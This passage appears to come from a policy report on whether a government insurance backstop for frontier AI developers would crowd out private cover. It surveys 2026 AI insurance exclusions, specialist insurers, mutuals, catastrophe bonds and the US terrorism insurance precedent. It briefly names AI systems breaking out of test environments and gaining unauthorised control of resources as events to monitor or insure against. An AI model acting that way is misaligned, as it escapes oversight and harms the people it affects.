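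In the closest precedent, Zhou and colleagues used the method to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, would have earned a high score, while those who predicted a rise between those ranges would have earned a negative one. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the method's assumptions did not hold. A fee based on such scores would be hard to defend in court.

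Simpler methods, such as reciprocal scoring, may do better. Organisers divide forecasters into groups and reward each group for coming close to another group's median forecast. Karger and colleagues tested a version by randomly assigning 1,284 online participants to three payment schemes. Participants rewarded for predicting a skilled team's forecasts were more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid according to what happened. Lehmann warns that an expert with unusual private knowledge may keep quiet under this method, because the other group is unlikely to have it. Trout, too, had become more cautious by 2025, writing that "considerable work remains" before such methods could help governments price a backstop.

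A government could also survey experts to set the charge for a backstop that kept insurers in place. The survey would then need to detect only about a third of a developer's improvement to make the $20 million programme worthwhile, and the experts could base their answers on the insurer's inspections. The insurer would have the same motive as a developer to play down the risk, so officials would need to publish the inspection results or have someone else check them.

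## Whether private insurers would cover frontier developers without the state

A public backstop can displace only cover that private insurers would otherwise have sold. No government has promised to pay for AI losses, so the cover that frontier developers hold now is the best evidence of what insurers offer without such a promise. This evidence is imperfect because the market is only a few years old and because insurers and developers may already expect a government rescue.

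Much of the news about AI insurance concerns businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. A bank that uses a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model face different kinds of claims, of very different sizes, so an insurer might be willing to cover the bank but not the developer.

### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most businesses that use AI have relied on insurance policies that don't mention it. Insurers now want the option to exclude AI from coverage. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. The news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

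Some of these exclusions are very broad. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on one from the insurer W.R. Berkley that applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, a business could therefore lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI played a part. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, confirmed in July 2026 that it was also preparing exclusions for AI agents.

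But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once they have permission for it, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that carriers are taking more interest in three ISO exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), how widely insurers apply them may not be clear until policies come up for renewal.

Insurers that do apply AI exclusions may annoy their customers. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

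The Geneva Association also published a chart that makes the gaps look larger than they are, and CSIS reads it as showing that insurers are retreating. The chart sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Each line covers only its own kind of loss, so if cyber insurance pays for an AI-related privacy breach and the other seven lines do not, the chart can show seven exclusions for a business that has the cover it needs.

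### What RAND found in insurers' filings

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 16, 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation studied the American market. They read the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. According to Hinton's (2026) account of the results, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, some carriers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither. That group's clients may well be covered, but they can expect a dispute when they claim.

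Romanosky and Robinson identified the excluding carriers from the carriers' filings and inferred by elimination which were silent on AI. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many carriers have adopted the AI exclusions. The filings come from the admitted market, where state regulators review policy wording. RAND found no standalone AI policies there, although several companies sell them, so the specialist market presumably operates mostly outside it. A large, unusual policy for a frontier developer would probably be sold outside it too, so the study is weak evidence about developers, though it is good evidence about ordinary businesses.

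According to Hinton, 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined concern intellectual property or improper training, and most of the defendants are companies that build models. By contrast, 599 of 713 recorded incidents involved misinformation and deepfakes. An insurer that wanted to reduce a developer's most common claims would start by checking where the developer's training data came from, which would not help contain a dangerous model. Weil's argument that the same precautions prevent small and large losses may hold for security failures, but it doesn't hold for copyright.

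RAND also lists ways many insured companies could suffer losses at once. Most involve technology, such as an attack that works on many AI systems or a failure in a model that many firms use. But a court ruling could have the same effect by making a common practice unlawful. An insurer could not foresee such a ruling through testing, and it could affect every frontier developer in the same week.

### What specialist insurers check

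A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. AXA XL covers companies that develop their own generative AI models, but not those that use someone else's, such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that a company that controls its model can show an underwriter its training data and tests, while a company that only uses the model cannot.

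Munich Re's monitoring is the most exact. Since 2018 it has sold aiSure, a policy that pays if a particular AI system exceeds an error rate agreed with the client. Munich Re does its own evaluation of the system, as it did for a tool that screens mortgage applications, and loses money if that evaluation is wrong.

Munich Re's method works for a mortgage tool because the tool does a narrow task and its mistakes can be counted. A general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, so it has no single error rate. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for many of the worst cases, since a model could help someone make a weapon by answering accurately. The method could extend to particular dangers, for instance by counting how often a model breaks out of a test environment, but no insurer appears to offer this.

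AIUC comes closer, because its standard and quarterly outside tests cover how AI agents behave. One of its named clients, ElevenLabs, is an AI company specialising in synthetic voices. The tests could put some pressure on frontier developers if they led clients to switch away from a developer whose model failed more often. Beazley's questions about AI governance are narrower, covering only how a client manages its own use of AI, and they resemble the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on for years.

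Many other underwriters have little information for assessing AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it.

Even the best of these insurers has little financial reason to study extreme losses. If AIUC's tests worked as well as the monitoring in the earlier $10 billion example, AIUC would save only $200,000 a year on a $50 million policy, while society would save $40 million. Its tests may still help prevent a catastrophe, but AIUC has reason to design them around smaller claims.

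### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The only public figure for a frontier developer's cover comes from the *Financial Times*. On October 8, 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, it reported that OpenAI had cover of "up to $300 million" for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. The retention, the insurers' names and any safety conditions remain private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the insurers tested OpenAI's models or simply charged enough to accept the risk without testing.

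Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide frontier models. His statement is more credible because Aon would earn more if it could arrange larger policies, although brokers also gain when clients think cover is scarce.

Anthropic's policy limits are unknown. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic made both disclosures in the IPO prospectus it published on October 26, 2026.

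In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that insurers might lack expertise. A backstop could make up for missing capacity by having the state pay for the largest losses, but it wouldn't improve insurers' understanding of frontier models.

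Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. The prospectus is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic lacks enough cover now, but it gives little indication of the most cover that insurers would ever sell.

Developers may also have been slow to seek insurance. In April 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a head of insurance to build that function "from the ground up". If developers have only just started looking, low coverage limits partly reflect weak demand, and private cover could grow quickly without state help.

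Contracts also reduce how much cover developers need. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, so the customer has to bear or insure most losses from a faulty model. But OpenAI and Anthropic protect customers against intellectual property claims, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no cap. A contract with a customer also doesn't bind other people the model harms, who would be many of the victims in a catastrophe.

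### Abraham and Sharkey's case for optimism

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic partly because older policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning AI. They compare today's "tiny bits" of explicit AI coverage to the beginnings of cyber insurance, which they say is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. State regulators counted only $9.46 billion in premiums for 2025, but the market is substantial by either figure.

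The wave of exclusions doesn't refute them, because 60 insurers filing exclusions in a year could be the start of a private market as easily as the failure of one. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised carriers on AI exclusions, describes how carriers first removed cyber losses from general policies and then sold a new product to cover them. Trout also sees exclusions as an opening for start-ups and specialist insurers.

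CSIS replies that AI cover would not mature until 2046 if it developed as slowly as cyber insurance did, and that businesses cannot wait that long. It adds that insurers have little idea what a typical AI claim costs. One chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. (CSIS is inconsistent about which three tests of insurability AI fails outright. One passage includes the size of the average loss, and another includes the frequency of losses instead.) It also warns that a single faulty model could lead to thousands of claims.

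The two sides disagree partly because they have different customers in mind. Abraham and Sharkey advise considering AI liability one category at a time, so that difficulty insuring one kind of harm isn't taken as evidence that the others are uninsurable. By that method, a shop's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic tool look insurable, but a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe might not be. Cyber insurance grew large while its insurers excluded some of the worst attacks. If AI insurance develops the same way, it will offer many businesses modest policies but give frontier developers little protection against catastrophe.

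Their optimism still matters for the timing of a backstop. Nothing in the 2026 market rules out a $1 billion private policy for a developer in 2031, and public cover for losses above $300 million would make such a policy harder to sell.

### A mutual owned by developers

Frontier developers could insure one another through a mutual. Dattani and two AIUC colleagues argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI's risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would give developers a reason to investigate themselves, and could use what they learned to revise its safety requirements.

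If five developers each paid $200 million into a mutual and agreed to share any further losses equally, a $3 billion disaster at one of them would use up the $1 billion fund and require another $400 million from each member. Monitoring that cut the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.4 percentage points would save the mutual $12 million a year on average. That would justify the $5 million programme in the earlier example, but not the $20 million one.

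The mutual can raise only as much capital as its members are able and willing to contribute, and a disaster could leave all of them short of money just as their bills came due. The most careful developer may stay out to avoid sharing losses with the least careful, which would leave the mutual with riskier members. Members would also have to show their rivals how their safeguards failed, which they might resist for good commercial reasons.

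A backstop could prevent a mutual from forming or help create one. If the government promised developers free cover above $500 million, they would have little reason to take on one another's losses above that point. If it instead promised to pay only after a mutual had paid, say, $5 billion, developers would need to form the mutual to get public cover.

### Catastrophe bonds

The bonds that AI Frontiers proposes would bypass insurers. A separate company would hold investors' money in safe assets until a disaster triggered payment, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly rate called a coupon.

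An independent body would monitor each developer by scoring its safety practices on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", and a better score would mean a lower coupon. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and accept outside audits.

AI Frontiers assumes that bond investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Because they know so little about the risk, they demand an additional four to six times that amount, for a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent. This makes the cover expensive, but it also increases how much a developer saves by reducing the risk. With a multiple of five, a developer would pay $12 million a year on a $100 million bond. Better safeguards that halved the expected annual loss, from $2 million to $1 million, would save the developer $6 million a year.

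That reward depends on the index reflecting the improvement. AI Frontiers compares the index to credit ratings. The index would share their main weakness, which is that the body calculating it would lose no money if it were wrong. Investors would lose money, but few of them could check a developer's safeguards themselves.

The event that triggers payment also affects the incentive. If the bond paid when a court awarded damages against the developer, victims might wait years. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of resources, would be faster but harder to define. The bond could also pay when industry-wide AI losses pass a set total. This avoids arguments about blame, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that it spreads the cost of one company's carelessness over the others.

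Private cover would be small at first. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of total cover, or at most $100 million each, a third of what OpenAI reportedly has already. According to AI Frontiers, total cover could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, that would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, though it also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion.

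Attracting investors to AI catastrophe bonds may be harder than funding the interest payments. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares, so a bondholder who also owned those shares would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

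AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a warning that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Free public cover for the same losses would remove that warning.

### Compulsory cover and captives

The mutual and the bonds both depend on developers choosing to pay for protection. The compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout favours would remove that choice, while leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory liability insurance on the model of nuclear power. Developers could not legally operate without cover, so an insurer's refusal would be very serious. They could no longer avoid inspection by going uninsured, although they could still look for an insurer that asked fewer questions.

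Such a law would need to deal with captives, the in-house insurers that would let developers avoid outside inspection. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored using captives too. Trout would ban only "pure" captives, which insure nobody but their parent. Mutuals would remain legal because their members bear one another's losses.

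A complete ban may be stricter than necessary. Captives often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, and a reinsurer with $200 million at stake has the same reason to inspect a developer as an insurer with the same amount at stake. A legislature could allow captives if outside companies carried a set share of the loss.

Insurers' capital would still limit how much cover the law could require. Suppose five developers each had to buy $500 million of cover, roughly the most that Trout expects insurers to supply. A single court ruling could lead all five to claim at once, and insurers would then need $2.5 billion. A legislature that required more cover might leave developers with no lawful way to operate, and they would then ask the state for the backstop that compulsory insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

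### Liability law and the demand for cover

Developers will pay for liability cover only if they expect to lose lawsuits. The law professor Mark Geistfeld writes in an abstract on LexBlog that many scholars believe victims will usually fail to prove negligence or a defect, because AI systems' decisions are opaque. Those scholars favour holding the companies that sell AI liable without such proof, which would make developers want much more insurance.

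According to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was arguing in October 2026 that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules. On November 12, officials on President Trump's AI task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that developers would report serious incidents. Eastland calls this a turnaround. The limits would apply to action by government agencies and wouldn't stop victims from suing, so they should have little direct effect on the demand for liability cover. The policy could help insurers if agencies shared the incident reports with them.

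### Where a backstop would meet private cover

How much private cover a backstop could displace depends on where it starts. The table divides one developer's loss by size.

| Part of the loss | Private cover in late 2026 | What public cover could displace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Specialist policies, sold mostly to businesses that use AI or build products with it | Existing cover, along with tests and governance checks |
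| $50 million to $300 million | OpenAI's reported policy | Existing cover, with unknown safety conditions |
| $300 million to $500 million | None reported | Cover that insurers say they might sell |
| $500 million to the low tens of billions | None reported | A future mutual, bonds or larger policies |
| Above that | None reported | Probably nothing |

A backstop that began at $500 million would not displace any cover that a frontier developer is known to hold. Almost all the monitoring that outsiders can observe concerns much smaller losses, so it would continue. The danger is in the fourth row, where private schemes are plausible but nobody has built them. Free public cover there could prevent these schemes from forming, and this effect would be hard to notice because no existing scheme would close.

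A backstop for each insurer's total AI losses could also pay claims under old policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Those policies hold most of the private money now exposed to losses from AI agents. Insurers do almost no AI monitoring under them, so a backstop would displace little at first. But fear of large, unpriced losses is now pushing insurers to find out how their clients use AI, or to exclude AI losses from cover. If the state took over those losses, insurers might keep the cover in place without finding out how clients use AI.

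## What the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act did to private cover, expertise and data

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is the closest American precedent for a backstop that works through insurers. It has been in force for 24 years, but the Treasury has never paid a claim under it. The evidence on crowding out therefore comes from what insurers have charged, sold and learned without any such payments.

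### Terrorism cover before and after September 11

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism cover in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. Insurers had been warned about the risk. Rhee recounts that an Irish Republican Army bomb in London cost them $671 million in 1992, and that Swiss Re wrote the next year that a single bomb could do billions of dollars of damage. American insurers had no public backstop and their own capital was fully exposed, yet they did not charge for the risk, so they had no premium to cut for clients who reduced it. This supports the sceptics' view that having money at stake does not by itself make insurers monitor.

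Webel's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, puts insured losses from the September 11 attacks at about $60 billion in current dollars. Reinsurers paid the largest share and were the first to stop covering terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* attributes their withdrawal to a lack of public data and models, without which they could not price the risk. Primary insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and most regulators agreed. Rhee says the new exclusion limited cover to losses of $25 million or less.

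Rhee also points out that few insurers got into financial trouble, whereas Hurricane Andrew had bankrupted 12 small ones in 1992. Insurers left the market because they did not know how large the next loss might be. AI insurers in 2026 give the same reason for their exclusions, though they have not yet had a catastrophic loss. The terrorism cover that remained was expensive, so it appealed mainly to the owners of famous buildings and their lenders, who thought those buildings were the most likely targets. Insurers could not spread the risk over many safer clients, which made them even less willing to sell.

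Supporters of a backstop warned that builders and property buyers could not borrow without terrorism cover. The Congressional Research Service calls the evidence of wider economic damage largely anecdotal.

### How the Act divides a loss

Congress passed the Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure. It requires insurers that sell the main kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance to offer terrorism cover too. Businesses may decline, and the insurer may then exclude terrorism from their policies. Federal law does not limit the price, although state regulators often can.

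In return, the Treasury reimburses insurers for part of their losses from any attack that its Secretary certifies as terrorism. The attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses to qualify, and the industry's losses from certified attacks must pass $200 million in a year before the Treasury pays anything. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the lines the Act covers. Above that, the Treasury pays 80 percent and the insurer pays 20 percent. Once total losses reach $100 billion, the Treasury and the insurers that have met their deductibles stop paying. Policyholders bear the rest unless Congress helps them.

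Insurers pay no premium for this protection. The government recovers some of its money afterwards by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance policies. In 2025, it had to do this if insurers' unreimbursed losses were less than about $53.3 billion, and it would collect 140 percent of the shortfall. Rhee, writing when the rate was 133 percent, explains that the extra 33 percent was meant to make up for the tax revenue lost when businesses deduct the surcharge.

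If an attack cost insurers $60 billion, about as much as September 11, and the Treasury reimbursed half, the $30 billion left to insurers would be $23.3 billion below the threshold. The Treasury would then have to collect about $32.6 billion in surcharges. For an attack of that size, the Act works more like a loan than a gift. But commercial policyholders in general would pay the surcharges, so recoupment does little to restore a carrier's reason to monitor.

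The subsidy is larger for worse attacks. If insurers' own losses exceed the threshold, the Treasury can choose whether to impose a surcharge, which cannot exceed 3 percent of premiums. Taxpayers could therefore bear much of the cost of the largest attacks, although the government charges nothing in advance for this cover.

### How insurers' share grew

Congress extended the Act in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The first three extensions made insurers bear more of a large loss, either immediately or through recoupment. The table applies the terms in force in different years to a hypothetical insurer with $5 billion of premiums in the covered lines and $3 billion of terrorism claims.

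| Year | Deductible, as a share of premiums | Treasury's share above it | Industry losses needed before the Treasury pays | Carrier pays | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7 percent | 90 percent | No such minimum | $615 million | $2.385 billion |
| 2005 | 15 percent | 90 percent | No such minimum | $975 million | $2.025 billion |
| 2007 | 20 percent | 85 percent | $100 million | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
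| 2020 onwards | 20 percent | 80 percent | $200 million | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

The carrier's share more than doubled, with most of the rise in the first five years, and terrorism cover remained widely available throughout. This shows that a legislature can withdraw a backstop in steps without losing the private market, at least while no disaster occurs.

Insurers' share has also grown without new laws, because the deductible rises with premiums. Insurers' combined deductibles were about $42 billion in 2017 and $63 billion in 2024. The $100 billion cap has not changed since 2002; adjusted for inflation, it would be nearly $180 billion. If an attack spread its losses evenly over every insurer, the layer of losses that the Treasury shares would have shrunk from $58 billion to $37 billion in those seven years. A real attack would hit a few insurers much harder than the rest, so the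 Treasury would start paying well before total losses reached $63 billion. Still, a deductible tied to premiums and a cap fixed in dollars shrink a backstop without a vote in Congress, which avoids some of the lobbying that a vote would attract.

### The 2026 renewal

The Act is due to expire at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on September 28, but the two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Neither bill had become law when the Senate voted, because the two chambers still had to agree on one text. APPA, the trade association for public power utilities, says senators had also offered their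 version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The differences between the bills hardly affect how much insurers stand to lose. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, changes only dates. Under both bills, the Treasury pays nothing until losses pass $200 million, so the higher minimum would save it very little.

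The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) describes an amendment that would have mattered more, which the committee rejected by 49 votes to 2. Representative John Rose proposed cutting the Treasury's share to 70 percent, raising the $200 million minimum to $250 million, and shortening the extension to five years. His amendment also called for a study of charging insurers an annual fee. With a 70 percent Treasury share, the hypothetical carrier in the table would have paid $1.6 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

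That vote suggests that supporters of an AI backstop may struggle to add a charge later if the scheme starts out free. After 24 years, the committee would not order even a study of a fee. Congress did increase insurers' share while its members still remembered the original bargain, but it has not done so since 2015.

### Evidence that the Act displaced private cover

The most direct early test used share prices. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) examined 13 events leading up to the Act's passage and estimated how far companies' shares moved in response, beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. If investors thought the Act would solve a serious problem, shares in the businesses that needed terrorism cover should have risen.

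Brown and colleagues found that the Act had largely negative effects on the share prices of banks, builders, property trusts, transport companies and utilities. The effect on property and casualty insurers was neutral at best, which is surprising for a law that gave them free reinsurance. The researchers suggest that the duty to offer terrorism cover cancelled out the benefit.

Brown and colleagues offer three explanations for the other industries' losses. The Act may have crowded out better private solutions. It also did nothing specific about nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. And investors may have concluded that a formal scheme made an emergency rescue after an attack less likely. The third explanation is the reverse of the charity hazard argument for an AI backstop, since it implies that a formal promise can replace a more generous informal one. Share prices cannot distinguish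 between these explanations, and they reflect what investors expected in 2002, before insurers had had time to react.

Jaffee and Russell later concluded that the Act crowded out private cover for the largest losses, which is consistent with the Act's terms. An insurer has reason to buy private reinsurance for its deductible and its 20 percent share of losses above that, but not for the 80 percent that the Treasury covers for free. As the deductible rose, private reinsurers could cover more of each loss, so any crowding out should have shrunk.

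In Holtz-Eakin's 2005 testimony, the Congressional Budget Office criticized free reinsurance based on an economic judgment about the scheme's design, without estimating how free reinsurance affected precautions. The insurance lobbyist Jimi Grande said in a June 2026 statement, quoted by Hemenway, that the Act had enabled a quarter-century of large construction projects "at no cost to the taxpayers". Taxpayers have paid no claims, but they have carried the risk of a very large one without charging for it.

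### Evidence that the Act brought cover in

Working with the consulting firm Analysis Group, Hubbard, Deal and Hess (2005) wrote the main economic study in favour of renewal, *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk*. Insurance trade associations paid for the research. The study estimated that letting the Act expire would reduce American output by about 0.4 percent within a few years, even without an attack, because some businesses would lose cover and put off investment.

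The estimate depends on how much private cover would disappear and how strongly businesses would react, and nobody had observed either outside the months after September 11. The sponsors had a clear interest in the answer, although that does not make it wrong. Even if Hubbard and co-authors were right about output, they would have shown that public money supported the supply of cover, but not how closely insurers examined their clients.

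Market figures since then are also favourable to the Act. Webel reports that the median price of terrorism cover fell from more than 7 percent of the total property premium in 2003 to around 3 percent by 2013. The Treasury's reports on the scheme's effectiveness have generally found prices between 2.5 and 3 percent where insurers charge separately, and describe a stable market with affordable cover. Estimates of the share of businesses that buy terrorism cover range from about 60 percent to nearly 80 percent, depending on the measure.

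American property and casualty insurers also have about twice as much capital as they did at the start of 2002, after adjusting for inflation. Their assets exceeded their liabilities by $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024. Including captives, insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023 and paid almost no terrorism claims. That is more than another September 11 would cost, though most of the money has presumably gone to expenses, profits and other claims. The world's reinsurers had about $650 billion of capital in 2025, but they would also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes, and it is unclear how much they would risk on terrorism.

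These trends are consistent with crowding in, but other causes could have produced them. The Act requires insurers to offer the cover, free reinsurance makes it cheaper, and years without a catastrophic attack have reduced fear of one. The legal duty to offer cover makes the Act an especially poor guide to an AI backstop that lets insurers refuse. Its record does not prove that public money alone would be enough to get insurers to cover AI losses.

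The duty to offer terrorism cover also has a large gap. Most commercial policies exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological causes, and the duty permits this because the exclusions apply whether an accident or a terrorist is responsible. Webel considers such attacks the most likely source of very large losses, yet many businesses that have bought terrorism insurance may have no cover for them. The main exception is workers' compensation, which most states require to cover injuries from any source. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office found that insurers generally remained unwilling to cover such attacks, despite the backstop.

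An AI scheme could have the same gap. If insurers excluded every loss involving AI from their policies, a backstop that reimbursed them for AI catastrophes would have nothing to reimburse. Congress would then have to override the AI exclusions that state regulators have been approving, or pay victims or developers directly.

### The missing comparison

To measure crowding out, researchers would need to compare the same market with and without the Act. They have had two periods without it to study, and neither is much use. The first was the 14 months between the attacks and the Act's passage, when insurers had just suffered a record loss and were waiting to see what Congress would do. Some would probably have returned to the market as prices rose, but no one can tell how many or how soon.

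The second lapse lasted 12 days. Congress let the Act expire at the end of 2014 and revived it in January 2015. Some policies had clauses that removed terrorism cover if the Act lapsed, and these took effect, which is good evidence that some insurers were unwilling to carry the risk alone. But the lapse was too short for reinsurers to build a business, and insurers had no reason to retrain their underwriters while Congress was already working on a renewal.

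The years before September 2001 are not a fair comparison either, because insurers then considered catastrophic terrorism too unlikely to charge for. Comparing the US with other countries would also be difficult, since many had their own terrorism insurance pools.

Private insurers sell a small part of current terrorism cover without the Act's support. The Treasury found that 74 percent of standalone terrorism policies in 2024 were eligible for federal reimbursement, so about a quarter were not. But the ineligible policies may protect different kinds of property, in different places, from the ones the Act supports, so they do not show what insurers would charge to cover a skyscraper in Manhattan if the Treasury withdrew.

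The gradual rise in insurers' share of losses might be a better natural experiment. If the backstop had been weakening insurers' discipline, they should have become choosier as their deductible rose from 7 to 20 percent of premiums. But the steepest increases came between 2003 and 2007, when capital was recovering and fear of an attack was fading. Regulators also collected little detailed data on terrorism insurance until after the 2015 law, so researchers had to rely mostly on private surveys for earlier years.

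### What Michel-Kerjan and Raschky measured

A 2011 article by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, comes closer to testing how insurers behaved under the Act. It compares how widely insurers spread their terrorism cover with how widely they spread their ordinary property cover, which is the baseline because insurers sell it without free federal reinsurance. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky report that insurers diversified less in terrorism, and interpret this as a sign of moral hazard.

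The reasoning is that an insurer normally avoids concentrating its policies where one event could trigger many claims, but has less to fear from doing so if the Treasury will pay most of a large loss. An insurer could diversify badly and still inspect every client thoroughly. The result is therefore evidence that public reinsurance can make insurers take more risk themselves, but not that it makes them monitor their clients less.

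The pattern of demand could also explain the gap. Demand for terrorism cover is strongest in a few big cities and among owners of prominent buildings, so even a cautious insurer may end up with a terrorism business that is more concentrated than its property business. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing insurers whose losses would probably exceed their deductible with similar insurers whose losses would not.

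Even so, the finding supports the worry that a backstop for a carrier's total AI losses would make the carrier less wary of insuring hundreds of businesses that rely on one model, though its questionnaires to individual clients might look as thorough as before.

### What happened to expertise

Congress hoped the Act would give insurers time to learn how to price terrorism risk. By 2005, Holtz-Eakin thought they were using that time well. Twenty years later, Webel judged that insurers' tools for managing terrorism risk had not developed as successfully as Congress had perhaps hoped.

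Both judgments can be right, because a terrorism model estimates both the damage an attack would do and the chance that it will happen. Engineers can estimate what a truck bomb would do to a particular building and its neighbours, and an insurer that knows its clients' addresses can add up its losses. The chance that anyone will attack that building is much harder to estimate, because attacks are rare, governments keep much of the relevant intelligence secret, and terrorists change their methods. An insurer can use the damage estimates to avoid covering too many offices on one street, but it needs to know the chance of an attack to tell whether it is charging enough.

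The Act may have slowed this learning, since insurers would have had more reason to study the largest attacks if they had to pay for them. But secrecy and the scarcity of attacks would have limited what insurers could learn even without the Act. Better public access to intelligence might have improved their models more than a higher deductible would have.

Judging by prices, insurers rarely reward clients for precautions against terrorism. Webel says insurers make no specific charge for 30 to 35 percent of terrorism cover, so they cannot offer a discount on it. Where they do charge, the sums are small. A business that pays $1 million a year for property insurance might pay another $30,000 for terrorism cover. A 10 percent discount for installing barriers would save it $3,000 a year, too little to pay for many barriers.

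The duty to offer cover may also discourage safety conditions. Under the Act, terrorism cover must not differ materially from the policy's other cover in its terms, amounts and limits. A carrier might break that rule if it required barriers as a condition of paying for a terrorist attack but not for a fire. If so, the rule limited what insurers could require of policyholders, even as it widened access to cover. That effect would come from the rule rather than the backstop's money, and lawmakers could avoid it in an AI scheme by expressly allowing carriers to require safeguards.

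Even without the Act, insurers might not have required much security from policyholders. Hemenway (2026), in *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*, quotes Grande's warning that terrorists, unlike natural disasters, adapt to people's precautions. If guards at one tower send an attacker to another, society may be no safer, and the first tower's insurer saves money only if it doesn't also cover the second. Weak security conditions in terrorism insurance are therefore poor evidence that a backstop would weaken insurers' conditions in a field where precautions work better.

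### Treasury's data calls

The clearest gain in knowledge under the Act came from a legal duty to report. The 2015 law ordered yearly data collection, which has let officials track premiums, prices and how many businesses buy cover. Before that, they pieced this information together from surveys by brokers and others.

This is a public gain in data, but it is not obvious that the backstop caused it. Congress waited 12 years to order the collection, and it could have ordered the same reports from insurers that received no help. The backstop made the order easier to justify, because the government had a direct interest in knowing how much it might have to pay. It also gave the Treasury a continuing reason to read the replies.

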